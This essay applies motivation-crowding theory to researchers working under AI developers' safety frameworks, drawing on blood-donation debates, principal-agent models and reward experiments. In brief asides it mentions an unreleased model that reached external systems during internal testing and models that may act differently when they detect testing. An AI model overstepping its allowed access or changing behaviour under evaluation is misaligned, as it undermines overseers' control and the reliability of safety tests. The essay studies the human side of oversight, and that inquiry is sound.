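# Motivation Crowding and Safety Rules at AI Developers: Do Required Procedures Displace Researchers' Own Concern?

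## The question and the safety rules it concerns

Motivation crowding is the idea that an outside reward, rule or check can change a person's own reasons for doing something. Psychologists and economists call the effect crowding out when it weakens a motive the person already had, and crowding in when it strengthens one. Most of the research concerns pay, fines and supervision, in laboratories and in ordinary jobs. The same question arises at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some of their researchers worried about the dangers of AI before any procedure required them to consider those dangers, and formal safety requirements now shape a good part of their working week. No published study appears to have measured how the requirements affect that worry. The evidence has to come from other settings, and how far it applies to AI developers has to be judged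 case by case.

A hypothetical researcher at such a company studies how people could misuse a new model. For two years, she chose which tests to run and also spent about eight hours a week following hunches, such as whether the model behaved differently when it could tell it was being tested. Then the company adopted a formal policy that required her to complete and write up a set of tests. A year later, she spends two hours a week on her hunches.

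Her safety concern is her own wish to prevent harm from AI, which would lead her to do safety work even if nothing required it. Counting her hours doesn't show whether that concern has changed. It may have weakened, if she now thinks of danger as only what the list covers and no longer spends free afternoons looking for more. It may have strengthened, if because of the list she believes the company is serious and has colleagues who argue with her about the results. Or it may be unchanged, and the six hours went to paperwork.

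The count also leaves out her colleague, who never followed a hunch but now runs the required tests too. This is the disciplining effect, which ordinarily occurs when a rule increases the penalty for shirking. The company may therefore get more safety work in total while the researcher cares less. Whether the company has gained depends on how much she used to find through safety work that no procedure required.

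### What a safety framework asks of staff

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which AI capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The basic conditional promise, as Anthropic (2026) described it when announcing the policy's third version, is that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

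The tests check whether a model has reached such a level. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns automating AI research, and a model would meet it if, for example, it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones.

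Test results rarely settle how risky a model is. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests do not show that it is high. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Staff therefore have to judge what the evidence means. Someone who cares about the answer will probably investigate further than someone who just wants to finish the form, so concern for safety matters within the required work as well as outside it.

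When a model reaches a capability level that requires safeguards, some people must build them and others must judge them. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that oversees OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, recommends what level and type of safeguard to require. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), bounties for people who find weaknesses, and teams that attack the defences.

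Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and draft the text, colleagues comment on weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), more than sixty pages cover misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and argue for eight numbered claims. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

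Frameworks require much less for dangers that nobody has identified yet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores describe the documents as they stood in 2025, and a company may do more than its framework promises. Even so, the researcher's eight hours went into a kind of search that most frameworks barely cover. If no rule requires that search, it depends on people who want to do it, so a loss of safety concern would probably do the most damage there.

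### Company policy and the laws behind it

Developers can and do rewrite their own frameworks at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. The July version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing.

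Laws now give these policies some force:

- **EU AI Act.** The Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to supply a framework to the EU AI Office; the European Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations since August 2026.
- **California's SB 53.** In effect since January 2026, it obliges developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, in the wording that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
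- **New York's RAISE Act.** From 1 January 2027 it will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines that Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts at up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.
- **Illinois's SB 315.** This law, too, starts in 2027, Chip Dispatch reports.

Company policy and legal duty overlap only partly. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents and keeps the RSP for the risks it considers most serious. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover the Californian law and the European code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A test on the researcher's list may therefore come from her employer's choice, from a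 statute, or from both. She may well feel differently about a test that colleagues devised because they shared her worry than about one that lawyers added to avoid a fine.

SB 53 fines the developer, not the researcher, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the money. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise things it can easily document. The researcher faces a deadline, a template and a manager who wants her to respect both. Experiments in which people personally lose money for disobeying are therefore an imperfect match for her situation.

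### Crowding out and what resembles it

If crowding out explains the six missing hours, the researcher is less motivated to search than she was. Lighter duties alone would not bring her searches back. The company would have to change how it imposes the rule, perhaps by letting her help write the list or explaining what each test is for.

Time displacement would look the same as motivation crowding on the researcher's timesheet. Required tasks would use up hours that would have gone to other safety work, but her motivation would stay the same. The remedy would be more staff, more automation of routine tests, or a shorter list of requirements. The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy complained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". That sounds more like misdirected effort than lost concern. In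 principle, a developer could distinguish the two explanations by removing the required tasks for a week, without saying what to do instead, and seeing whether the researcher returns to her own hunches. Psychologists have used much the same design, with puzzles, since the early 1970s. A negative result would need cautious interpretation, because a week may be too short for someone who is tired.

Letter compliance means meeting the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose, and finding it requires looking at how the required tests were run. Suppose researchers must test whether a model can plan a cyberattack. A researcher asks it once, gets a refusal and records a pass. Drawing out everything a model can do is called elicitation, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP in 2024, it found that some of its tests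 had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It also found a conflict between the testing deadline and the purpose of the tests. One round finished three days after the three-month limit, and the company said the delay had allowed better elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

A company can reduce letter compliance by writing better requirements and having reviewers check the quality of the tests, even if nobody's motives change. Letter compliance also does not prove that researchers have lost their concern for safety, since a researcher who cares a great deal may rush a test she considers pointless to save time for one she believes in.

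Sorting is a change in who joins, stays or leaves, not in any one person's motives. Perhaps the researcher resigned in the spring, and the two hours a week belong to her successor, who completes checklists reliably but is less concerned about safety than she was. Surveys of the team before and after the policy would then show a fall in concern, although no individual's concern had fallen. Sorting could also raise the team's concern if a published framework attracts applicants who care about safety. To know whether sorting explained the fall, the company would have to examine its hiring and why people leave, using records that follow the same people over time.

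These processes can happen together, and one can hide the effect of another. If the list strengthened the researcher's concern but also took up thirty of her forty hours, she would still do less unrequired work. A manager who blamed the drop on crowding out might relax a rule that had strengthened her concern.

### What kind of motive is at stake

Many of the classic experiments start with people who enjoy a task, such as solving puzzles or drawing, and test whether a reward reduces their enjoyment. Psychologists call the motivation to do something for its own sake intrinsic. Safety concern is mostly an internalised motive, meaning that people have accepted the purpose of the work as their own, whether or not they like doing it. Reading hundreds of transcripts of a model's answers is dull, and people who do it carefully without being told to presumably think that an oversight could hurt someone.

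In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives his own account of this kind. Now Anthropic's chief executive, he began as a biologist and came to AI for its medical promise, then saw serious risks in it and had to ask himself whether to work in the field at all. He has an interest in appearing principled, and his job is very different from that of a researcher with a list of tests to run, but the reasons he gives are moral and have little to do with enjoying the work of testing models.

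A payment or a deadline can plausibly take the pleasure out of a puzzle, but it is less obvious that either could shake someone's belief that a certain outcome would be terrible. Moral motives can weaken in other ways, though. A researcher may decide that whoever signs the report is now responsible, or she may take a compulsory checklist as a sign that the company does not trust her to look for herself. In either case, she could stop searching for the danger while still believing it is real.

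Some of the work is also enjoyable, because getting past a model's defences is often a good puzzle. The classic experiments may apply fairly directly to that part. For the rest, the closer comparison is with people who already accept a rule's purpose and are then ordered to follow it.

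## Theories of how outside rules change a person's own motives

### Blood donation and two puzzled economists

Much of the debate about crowding out began with Richard Titmuss's *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared blood donation in Britain, where donors received a cup of tea, with the United States, where about a third of blood came from people who sold it. Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued that a market in blood weakens the wish to give, even among people who have not been offered money. Most donors give blood because they think somebody needs it, not because they enjoy it, so they have more in common with a safety researcher reading dull transcripts than with someone who likes puzzles.

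Singer's *Altruism and Commerce* (1973) used Titmuss's figures to defend his claim. Donations in England and Wales rose by 31 per cent between 1961 and 1967. Over the same years, American blood banks with mostly unpaid donors collected less blood, while those that mostly paid donors collected more. In New York, voluntary community donations fell from 20 per cent of the supply in 1956 to 1 per cent in 1966. These trends fit the claim, but they would look the same if American hospitals had turned to paid donors because there were already too few volunteers.

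In *Blood and Thunder* (1971), the economist Robert Solow suspected that this was the real order of events. He agreed with Titmuss that the British system worked better and wasted far less blood, but found his claim about altruism far-fetched. Solow wrote that he had often failed to turn up at blood drives himself, and that the existence of a market had never been a reason. The sociologist Nathan Glazer asked some students during a Harvard blood drive, and none of them mentioned the market either. This evidence is weak, but Titmuss's evidence on the same point was no stronger.

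Solow accepted that buying blood made it more dangerous. By one report, 3.6 per cent of American hospital patients who had a transfusion later contracted hepatitis, while no British study had found a rate above 1 per cent. Doctors had no practical test for the disease and relied on donors to mention past infections. Payment gave people who needed the money a reason to keep quiet, and it attracted poorer people, who were more likely to carry the disease. The first effect is an ordinary response to an incentive and the second is sorting, so the blood could get worse without any one donor becoming less generous. Titmuss pointed out that no modern society had laws to make donors tell the truth about their health. An AI developer relies on its researchers in a similar way when they decide whether an odd transcript deserves another look.

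Kenneth Arrow, another economist who reviewed the book, could not see why a market should make anyone less altruistic. According to Singer, Arrow reasoned that a market only adds an option, since people can still give their blood. He also thought altruism was scarce and that society should save it for cases where prices fail. Singer answered that altruism may grow with use, and that a market removes part of the reason to give. One donor in Titmuss's survey, a machine operator, wrote that people can't get blood from supermarkets, so others have to come forward. If patients could buy blood, her donation would matter less. A safety researcher might similarly assume that somebody else will find the problem once her company has a testing team and a checklist.

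Titmuss largely won the practical argument. In *Last Best Gifts*, Healy credits Titmuss's book with prompting the United States to reorganise its blood supply around voluntary donation. *Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market* describes his case as badly put but substantially correct, and points to the British haemophiliacs who caught the AIDS virus, almost certainly from imported blood products. Those infections are evidence about contaminated blood more than about donors' motives. They don't answer Arrow's question of why an extra incentive should weaken a motive that is already there.

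### A model with two opposing effects

Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, attribute the economists' puzzlement to two fields whose researchers ignored each other's work. Psychologists had been testing whether rewards reduce interest in a task, while economists assumed that a higher price for something increases its supply. Frey and Jegen's model keeps the economists' assumption and adds a second effect that can counteract the price effect. The model covers payments and also rules backed by penalties.

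In the model, an employer sets the strength of an external intervention, E, and a worker then chooses a level of performance, P. Performing brings the worker a benefit, B(P,E), and a cost, C(P,E). The benefit can include satisfaction, such as the researcher's relief at knowing that she has looked properly. She stops at the level P* where one more unit of performance would add as much cost as benefit:

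B_P = C_P

Here B_P is the extra benefit from slightly more performance, and C_P is the extra cost. To find out what a stricter rule does, differentiate both sides with respect to E. A change in E affects each side directly, and also indirectly because P* itself moves:

B_PE + B_PP × dP*/dE = C_PE + C_PP × dP*/dE

Collecting the terms in dP*/dE gives the result:

dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

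The denominator is always positive because each further hour of work is more tiring than the last (C_PP is above zero) and achieves less (B_PP is below zero). It affects how far performance moves, but the direction depends on the numerator.

C_PE is the disciplining effect. Making shirking more burdensome amounts to making performance less burdensome, so C_PE is negative and subtracting it raises performance. B_PE is the crowding effect, the change in what the worker gets out of performing well. It is negative if the rule reduces her satisfaction and positive if the rule increases it.

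Frey and Jegen distinguish three cases. Standard economics assumes that a rule does not affect the worker's own motivation (B_PE = 0), so a stricter rule always raises performance. If the rule also strengthens her motivation, performance rises further. If the rule weakens her motivation and has no disciplining effect, performance falls. Usually a rule both disciplines the worker and weakens her motivation, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Arrow and Solow assumed the standard case, in which Titmuss's claim makes no sense.

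An invented example applies this to safety work. Divide the researcher's effort into checked work, which a reviewer sees, and unchecked work, which nobody sees. Let m be the effort she would put into each without any rule, d the disciplining effect and k the crowding-out effect, and choose units so that the bottom of the fraction equals one. Crowding out affects both kinds of work, so B_PE is −k throughout. Discipline affects only checked work, because nobody can penalise her for skipping something they cannot see. C_PE is therefore −d for checked work and zero for the rest:

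Checked work: P = m + (d − k)E

Unchecked work: P = m − kE

If m = 10, d = 2, k = 0.5 and E = 4, checked work rises by six units, from 10 to 16, and unchecked work falls by two, from 10 to 8. The rule therefore lowers the total value of the work only if a unit of unchecked work is worth more than three units of checked work.

That threshold equals (d − k)/k, whatever the strength of the rule, and it is sensitive to k. If k were 1 instead of 0.5, checked work would rise to 14 and unchecked work would fall to 6, and the company would lose if unchecked work were worth more per unit than checked work. Both k and the relative value of the two kinds of work are guesses. Most hunches lead nowhere, but one might expose a danger that no test on the list covers.

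The example assumes that crowding out weakens the researcher's motive to pursue her hunches, but it may weaken only her motive for the required tests. The example also lets her total effort grow from 20 units to 24, as though her time were unlimited. If her time were limited, some of the extra checked work would replace unchecked work through time displacement, even with k at zero.

Frey and Jegen add that once a rule has destroyed the motive completely, further pressure raises effort in the ordinary way. In the example this happens at E = 20, where unchecked work reaches zero. After that, no concern is left to damage, and each tightening produces more checked work than it did before. A manager who looks only at completed tests would conclude that stricter rules work.

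Frey and Jegen considered the evidence for crowding effects compelling, but a later survey, *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out*, still describes their practical importance as controversial. Frey and Jegen suggest that the effects may be hard to find in business partly because successful firms have learned to use rewards and rules in ways that employees experience as supportive. This is less reassuring for safety work, because a firm that demoralises its sales staff sees the effect in its revenue but may not notice for years that its researchers have stopped looking for unknown dangers.

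### Control, competence and ownership

The algebra doesn't explain the psychological claim that k stands for. Frey and Jegen suggest that a rule might weaken a motive because people may feel that they no longer direct their own behaviour, or that whoever imposed the rule does not appreciate the commitment they already had.

Both ideas come largely from cognitive evaluation theory, which the American psychologist Edward Deci and colleagues developed in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the theory, the effect of a reward, deadline or check depends on how the person experiences it. If it feels controlling, she starts to see the cause of her behaviour as outside herself and loses interest in the task. If it mainly gives her information about how well she is doing, she feels more competent and her interest grows. Feedback that makes her feel incompetent reduces her interest.

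The same safety test could work either way. A manager might ask the researcher for a completed template by Friday and return it with a tick, or a reviewer might tell her that her third set of prompts drew out an ability everyone else had missed. According to the theory, even praise can feel controlling if it implies that she did as she should.

Frey and Jegen retell a story about a girl in a violin class whose teacher began awarding gold stars for time spent practising. She lost interest in difficult new pieces and played easy ones she already knew, because those earned the stars just as well. This is only an anecdote, but a safety team could make the same mistake by counting completed tests. Another reading is that the girl loved music as much as ever and played the easy pieces just to earn stars.

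The theory applies less to the dull parts of safety testing, because people who never enjoyed a task have no enjoyment to lose. Gagné and Deci's *Self-determination theory and work motivation* (2005) acknowledges that a simple split between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation made cognitive evaluation theory hard to apply in workplaces. Deci and Richard Ryan therefore built cognitive evaluation theory into a broader account, self-determination theory, in which outside pressure can gradually become a person's own reason for acting. Deci and Ryan (2008) hold that the type of motivation generally matters more than the amount. They distinguish autonomous motivation, in which people act with a sense of choice, from controlled motivation, in which people act under pressure.

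Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, describe a range that runs from external control to true self-regulation. The theory divides it into four steps, which a required safety test can illustrate:

- External regulation: the researcher runs the test because her manager will ask for the result.
- Introjection: she runs it because she would feel guilty or ashamed if she didn't.
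- Identification: she runs it because she accepts that the danger matters and that the test helps to detect it.
- Integration: the test fits with her other values, and careful checking has become part of how she sees her job.

Internalised concern for safety belongs at the last two steps. An observer would have trouble telling these from introjection, because a researcher who runs her tests to avoid guilt finishes them as punctually as one who believes they matter. The difference should appear in work that nobody expects of them, which they would feel less guilty about skipping.

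Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, propose that people naturally tend to take on rules for activities that are uninteresting but important. Whether they do so by introjection or integration depends on the social setting. Under this theory, it helps to explain a rule's purpose, acknowledge that the work is tedious, and leave people some choice in how they do it. A safety framework could therefore affect the researcher and her colleague in opposite ways. The colleague, who never followed a hunch, might start with external regulation and come to see the point of the tests. The researcher already saw the point, so she has more concern to lose if her manager treats the tests as a matter of obedience. Whether concern grows across the team depends on how many people of each kind work there.

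Reactance is a more combative response. The American psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966, proposing that people feel an urge to restore a freedom they believe they have when someone threatens it. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or resent whoever forbade it. For a researcher who agrees with the aim of a safety rule, the lost freedom is her choice of method. She might hurry through the company's list and put more effort into her own hunches to show that her judgement is still her own. Reactance could therefore reduce required work and increase unrequired work, the reverse of the numerical example. It should also be strongest among people who used to choose their own tests, since those who joined after the policy never had that freedom.

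### What people infer from a rule

Some economists were uneasy with a model that assumes people dislike control. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) instead derives crowding out from the employee's reasoning. An employer often knows something the employee doesn't, such as how unpleasant a task is or how good the employee is at it. The employee can infer some of this from the incentive the employer chooses.

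Suppose a worker succeeds at a task with probability θ. Success is worth V to him, and his manager adds a bonus, b, if he succeeds. If he knew the cost of the effort, c, he would accept the task whenever θ(V + b) is at least c, and a bigger bonus could only encourage him. But he has only a rough idea of c, while the manager knows it exactly. When c is high, she worries that he may have heard bad things about the task, so she is more willing to offer a bonus. He understands this, so a large bonus raises his estimate of c.

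Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker is certain to succeed at a task, values success at 11, and thinks the cost to him is equally likely to be 6 or 14. He expects a cost of 10, so he would do the task unpaid. Now suppose that managers offer a bonus of 4 only when the cost is 14. (In the full model, a manager with a hard task sometimes offers nothing, to hide how hard it is.) The worker infers from the bonus that the cost is 14 and still accepts, because success and the bonus are together worth 15. A year later the manager withdraws the bonus, and he refuses. The bonus worked while it lasted but reduced his motivation afterwards because he had learned that the task was costlier than he expected, although his tastes never changed.

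Employees can also take delegation as a sign of confidence if a manager gains more from giving decisions to able people than to weak ones. Replacing the researcher's free choice of tests with a list could therefore suggest distrust. Bénabou and Tirole later cited work by the economist Florian Herold in which strong incentives reveal distrust and so discourage people in other parts of the job. This is one way a rule about tests might reduce the time she spends on hunches.

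Bénabou and Tirole set two conditions for crowding out. The employer must know something relevant that the employee does not, and must be more inclined to impose the incentive when that information is unfavourable. They expect crowding out to be weaker in standardised jobs, where everyone with the same title works under the same terms.

Safety frameworks seem to meet these conditions only in part. The researcher probably knows more than her managers about how hard it is to test a model. She can infer little about what anyone thinks of her from a rule that covers the whole company, or one that California law imposes on every large developer. She could take extra checks more personally if managers imposed them on her team alone after a missed finding. But her managers know more than she does about whether the leadership will act on bad results, and she may look for clues about that in their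 rules.

The model also covers checks that work only some of the time. A threat of punishment strengthens compliance when the employee knows the monitoring is effective. When he expects not to be caught, only the discouraging inference affects his behavior. This gives a reason why the rule in the numerical example raised checked work and lowered unchecked work.

Bénabou and Tirole also warn that incentives can accompany poor performance even when they improve it, because employers offer the strongest incentives where they expect the least effort. Similarly, if a developer tightened its rules because researchers' concern was already fading, an observer who later saw strict rules and little concern might wrongly conclude that the rules had caused the decline.

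*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole's second paper on the subject, moves from what employees learn about the employer to what others learn about an employee from her good conduct. In its model, people do good for three reasons: they care about the cause, they want the reward, and they want to appear caring and not greedy. Onlookers see the deed but not the mixture of motives. They can infer a lot about a person from a generous act if there is no reward, but if there is one, they can't tell whether she did it for the cause or the money. A fine for not contributing obscures her motives in the same way.

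The model gives this a precise form. Let y be the size of the incentive. Onlookers who see someone contribute more than they expected raise their estimate of her public spirit, and the weight they give to the surprise is

1 / (1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²)

where σ_y measures how much people differ in their desire for money and σ_a how much they differ in public spirit, assuming the two are unrelated. If people differ equally in both, the weight is 1 with no incentive, 0.5 when y is 1, and 0.2 when y is 2. An incentive can therefore cost more in lost reputation than it adds in reward, and total contributions can fall. Bénabou and Tirole cite a blood-donation experiment in which payment cut women's willingness to join from 52 to 30 per cent, and the option of passing the money to charity restored it.

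Rules can change how people see their own motives even when no one else is watching. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past actions. A researcher who looks back on a year of required safety tests may see little evidence that she cares about safety, since she had to run the tests either way.

When a dangerous-capability test is voluntary, a researcher at an AI developer who runs it shows colleagues that she takes the risk seriously. Once everyone has to run it, running it no longer sets her apart. Unrequired safety work still does, so people who want recognition for their concern might do more of it. But colleagues would have to notice that work, and they are more likely to notice a finding presented to the whole team, which can establish someone's reputation, than an evening spent on a hunch that came to nothing.

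### When only the allocation of effort changes

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offer a rival account to motivation crowding, in which people do less of the work that isn't checked even though their motives haven't changed. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the tests measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this could happen even if every teacher cared as much as before.

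In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the personal burden depends only on the total, so effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome. Workers also enjoy working up to a limit, so a fixed wage still produces some effort, and up to that limit they are willing to divide their time however the employer prefers. If the employer rewards only the one task she can measure, the worker moves all of his time to it, because time spent on the other task earns nothing. For a home contractor whose attention to detail is essential but unmeasurable, they prove that the best contract of this kind has no performance pay at all.

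The researcher's week fits this fairly well. With a free choice, she might divide forty hours between tests and hunches as her team lead suggests. If promotion then comes to depend on completed reports, she spends most of her time on those. In the model, though, a worker drops the unrewarded task completely only if she doesn't mind which task she does. A researcher who believes that her hunches might prevent a disaster does mind, and she would give up some of them for a promotion but probably not all.

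The two kinds of work need not compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for how strongly to reward measured work when the other task is unmeasurable. In the top half of the formula, the employer starts with the value of measured work and subtracts a correction:

B_1 − B_2 × C_12/C_22

B_1 is the value of a little more measured work, and B_2 is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C_22 is the rate at which unmeasured work becomes harder as the worker does more of it. C_12 is positive if effort on one task makes the other harder, in which case the employer should weaken the incentive. It is negative if effort on one task makes the other easier, and then a stronger incentive on measured work also increases unmeasured work. A required test may help a researcher pursue hunches if it provides access to the model, working software and a strange result to follow up. It will hinder them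 if most of the effort goes into formatting the report.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing jobs so that one person has the easily measured tasks and another has the hard-to-measure ones, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could have one team run the required tests and leave another free to search for unknown dangers. That would protect time for following hunches, but it might worsen an existing crowding-out problem if the testing team came to see worrying about safety as somebody else's job.

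The two accounts differ on what happens after an employer drops an incentive or rule. Under the multitask model, unchecked work should recover at once. Under crowding out, the loss of motivation can persist, as it did for the worker who lost his bonus. Bénabou and Tirole also point out that the multitask model cannot explain why people in reward experiments later describe the activity as less interesting. A developer could therefore get some evidence about which account applies by asking staff what they think of the work.

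### How a rule can strengthen concern

The crowding term in Frey and Jegen's model can be positive. If k is −0.5 in the numerical example, the same rule raises checked work from 10 to 20 and unchecked work from 10 to 12, so the company no longer faces a trade-off between them.

Support is the route psychologists emphasise most. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), in *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*, conclude that people internalise reasons more readily in settings that satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and a sense of connection with others. Frey and Jegen describe a patient who kept forgetting her blood-pressure medicine despite warnings and several trips to the emergency room. A new doctor kept the prescription the same but asked her what time of day would suit her best, and she began to take it. A developer could similarly let researchers choose how to test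 for a danger while insisting that somebody tests for it.

A rule can also give staff encouraging information. The researcher may have suspected that her managers regarded safety as public relations. If they adopt a policy that could delay a profitable model, and then do delay one, she has better reason to think that her searches will affect decisions. She would have reason to think the opposite if a template never changed a decision. Bénabou and Tirole argue that discretionary rewards can also help, because rewarding work without being obliged to shows that the employer valued it.

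Rules may build a shared norm, meaning a common expectation about how people in a group will behave. Tirole (2009), in *Motivation intrinsèque, incitations et normes sociales*, discusses how law can alter such norms. The 2006 model predicts when one person's good conduct encourages the next. If nearly everyone in a group is public-spirited and there are few valid excuses, failing to contribute is shameful, and becomes more so as others join in. If contributing is rare and brings honour, each new contributor reduces that honour and the encouragement fades. Careless testing might be shameful on a safety team whose members all take the danger seriously. In a product group where few people do safety work, a rule could instead remove the distinction that volunteers enjoyed.

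Many people will contribute to a common effort only if they expect enough others to do the same. Economists call this conditional cooperation, and a rule can support it by giving people reason to expect that others will comply too. Singer recognised the pattern in himself, finding it hardest to be considerate among people who behaved selfishly and easier when others expected it of him.

In a hypothetical team of ten, two people always spend Friday afternoon looking for unlisted dangers, and the other eight would join if at least four colleagues did. Without a requirement, only the two do it. If the company requires three more to take part, the remaining five see five colleagues searching and join voluntarily. The company could then drop the requirement, because everyone now sees nine colleagues searching. These numbers are invented too, and the result depends on people being able to see what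 their colleagues do. If they can't, the requirement adds only three reluctant participants.

Assurance that others will do the same may matter between companies as well as within them. A researcher might think it pointless to spend three months on a test if a rival will release a similar model without one. A single company's policy cannot answer that objection, but legal duties that cover all the large developers weaken it. Staff are also most likely to regard legal duties as imposed from outside, so a statute could reassure them about competitors and still make the work feel less like their own.

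Applied to staff who already care about safety, the theories lead to different expectations:

| Theory | What changes in the person | Required tests | Unrequired safety work | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation crowding model | Her benefit from doing the work well | Increase, unless crowding out exceeds discipline | Falls if the rule feels controlling, rises if it feels supportive | Effort depends on how staff perceive a rule as well as on its penalties |
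| Cognitive evaluation theory | Her interest in the task | She completes them with less curiosity | Falls where she used to enjoy it, changes little where it was dull | The loss is greatest on the most interesting work |
| Self-determination theory | How far she accepts the rule's purpose as her own | Become more careful as she accepts the purpose | Rises or falls with her acceptance | Staff who had a say in the rule search more than staff who received it as an order |
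| Reactance | Her urge to regain a lost freedom | She resists or rushes them | May rise, as a way to assert independence | Long-serving staff react more strongly than new ones |
| Inference of distrust | Her beliefs about the task or her employer's opinion of her | Increase where checks are effective | Falls, above all where she expects no check | Rules aimed at one team do more damage than rules for everyone |
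| Clouded reputation | What her good conduct shows about her | Earn her less credit | May rise if colleagues can see it | Visible searches hold up better than private ones |
| Multitask model | How she divides her effort, with her motives unchanged | Increase | Falls if the two compete, rises if they help each other | Searches recover as soon as the incentive ends |
| Conditional cooperation | Her expectation of what others will do | Increase as others comply | Rises if she can see others searching | Concern spreads after compliance becomes visible |

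## Laboratory experiments on rewards and control

### Puzzles, felt-tip pens and free choice

Edward Deci suspected that if people were rewarded for an activity they already enjoyed, they would do it less after the rewards stopped than they had before. Most psychologists at the time expected a reward to increase a behaviour while it lasted, and the behaviour to return to its old level afterwards. Deci reported three small experiments on the question in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971).

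The best-known experiment involved 24 people and a puzzle whose three-dimensional pieces could be put together to match drawings. Each person attended three sessions on different days. During the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, on the pretext of fetching materials, and said that the participant could read magazines, continue with the puzzles or do anything else. He then secretly timed how long each person spent on the puzzles. In the second session, half the participants earned a dollar for every puzzle they solved. In the third, he told this group that there was not enough money to pay them again.

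Lavorata reports in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* that from the first session to the third, the paid group's puzzle time fell by 77.6 seconds relative to the unpaid group's, or about a sixth of the break. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, call the study underpowered and its result only marginally significant. This is a notable concession because Richard Ryan built self-determination theory with Deci. The design also doesn't rule out that paid participants left the puzzles alone because they were disappointed to hear that the money had run out.

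Deci's other two experiments were just as small. At a student newspaper, he paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks and paid another team nothing. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team improved little after the payments stopped. Because each condition had only one team, almost any difference between the teams could have produced this result. The other experiment repeated the puzzle design with praise instead of money. Participants who were praised stayed interested, while the others lost interest. Ryan and colleagues warn that this result is unreliable too, because the groups differed at the start.

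Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) addressed the problem of disappointment in a study of nursery school children who already liked drawing. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens. A second group drew and received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third received nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during ordinary play and watched who picked them up. Children who had expected the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those whose certificate was a surprise. Evidently, the reward reduced later drawing only when children had drawn in order to get it.

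Two years later, Lepper and Greene found that children who knew an adult was monitoring them as they solved puzzles also showed less interest in the puzzles afterward. Monitoring is closer to a safety framework than the certificates are, since AI developers check researchers' tests but rarely pay researchers for each one. However, a researcher can see why somebody should check a test for weapons risks, while nursery school children have no reason to think that an adult needs to watch them play.

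### The dispute over what the experiments add up to

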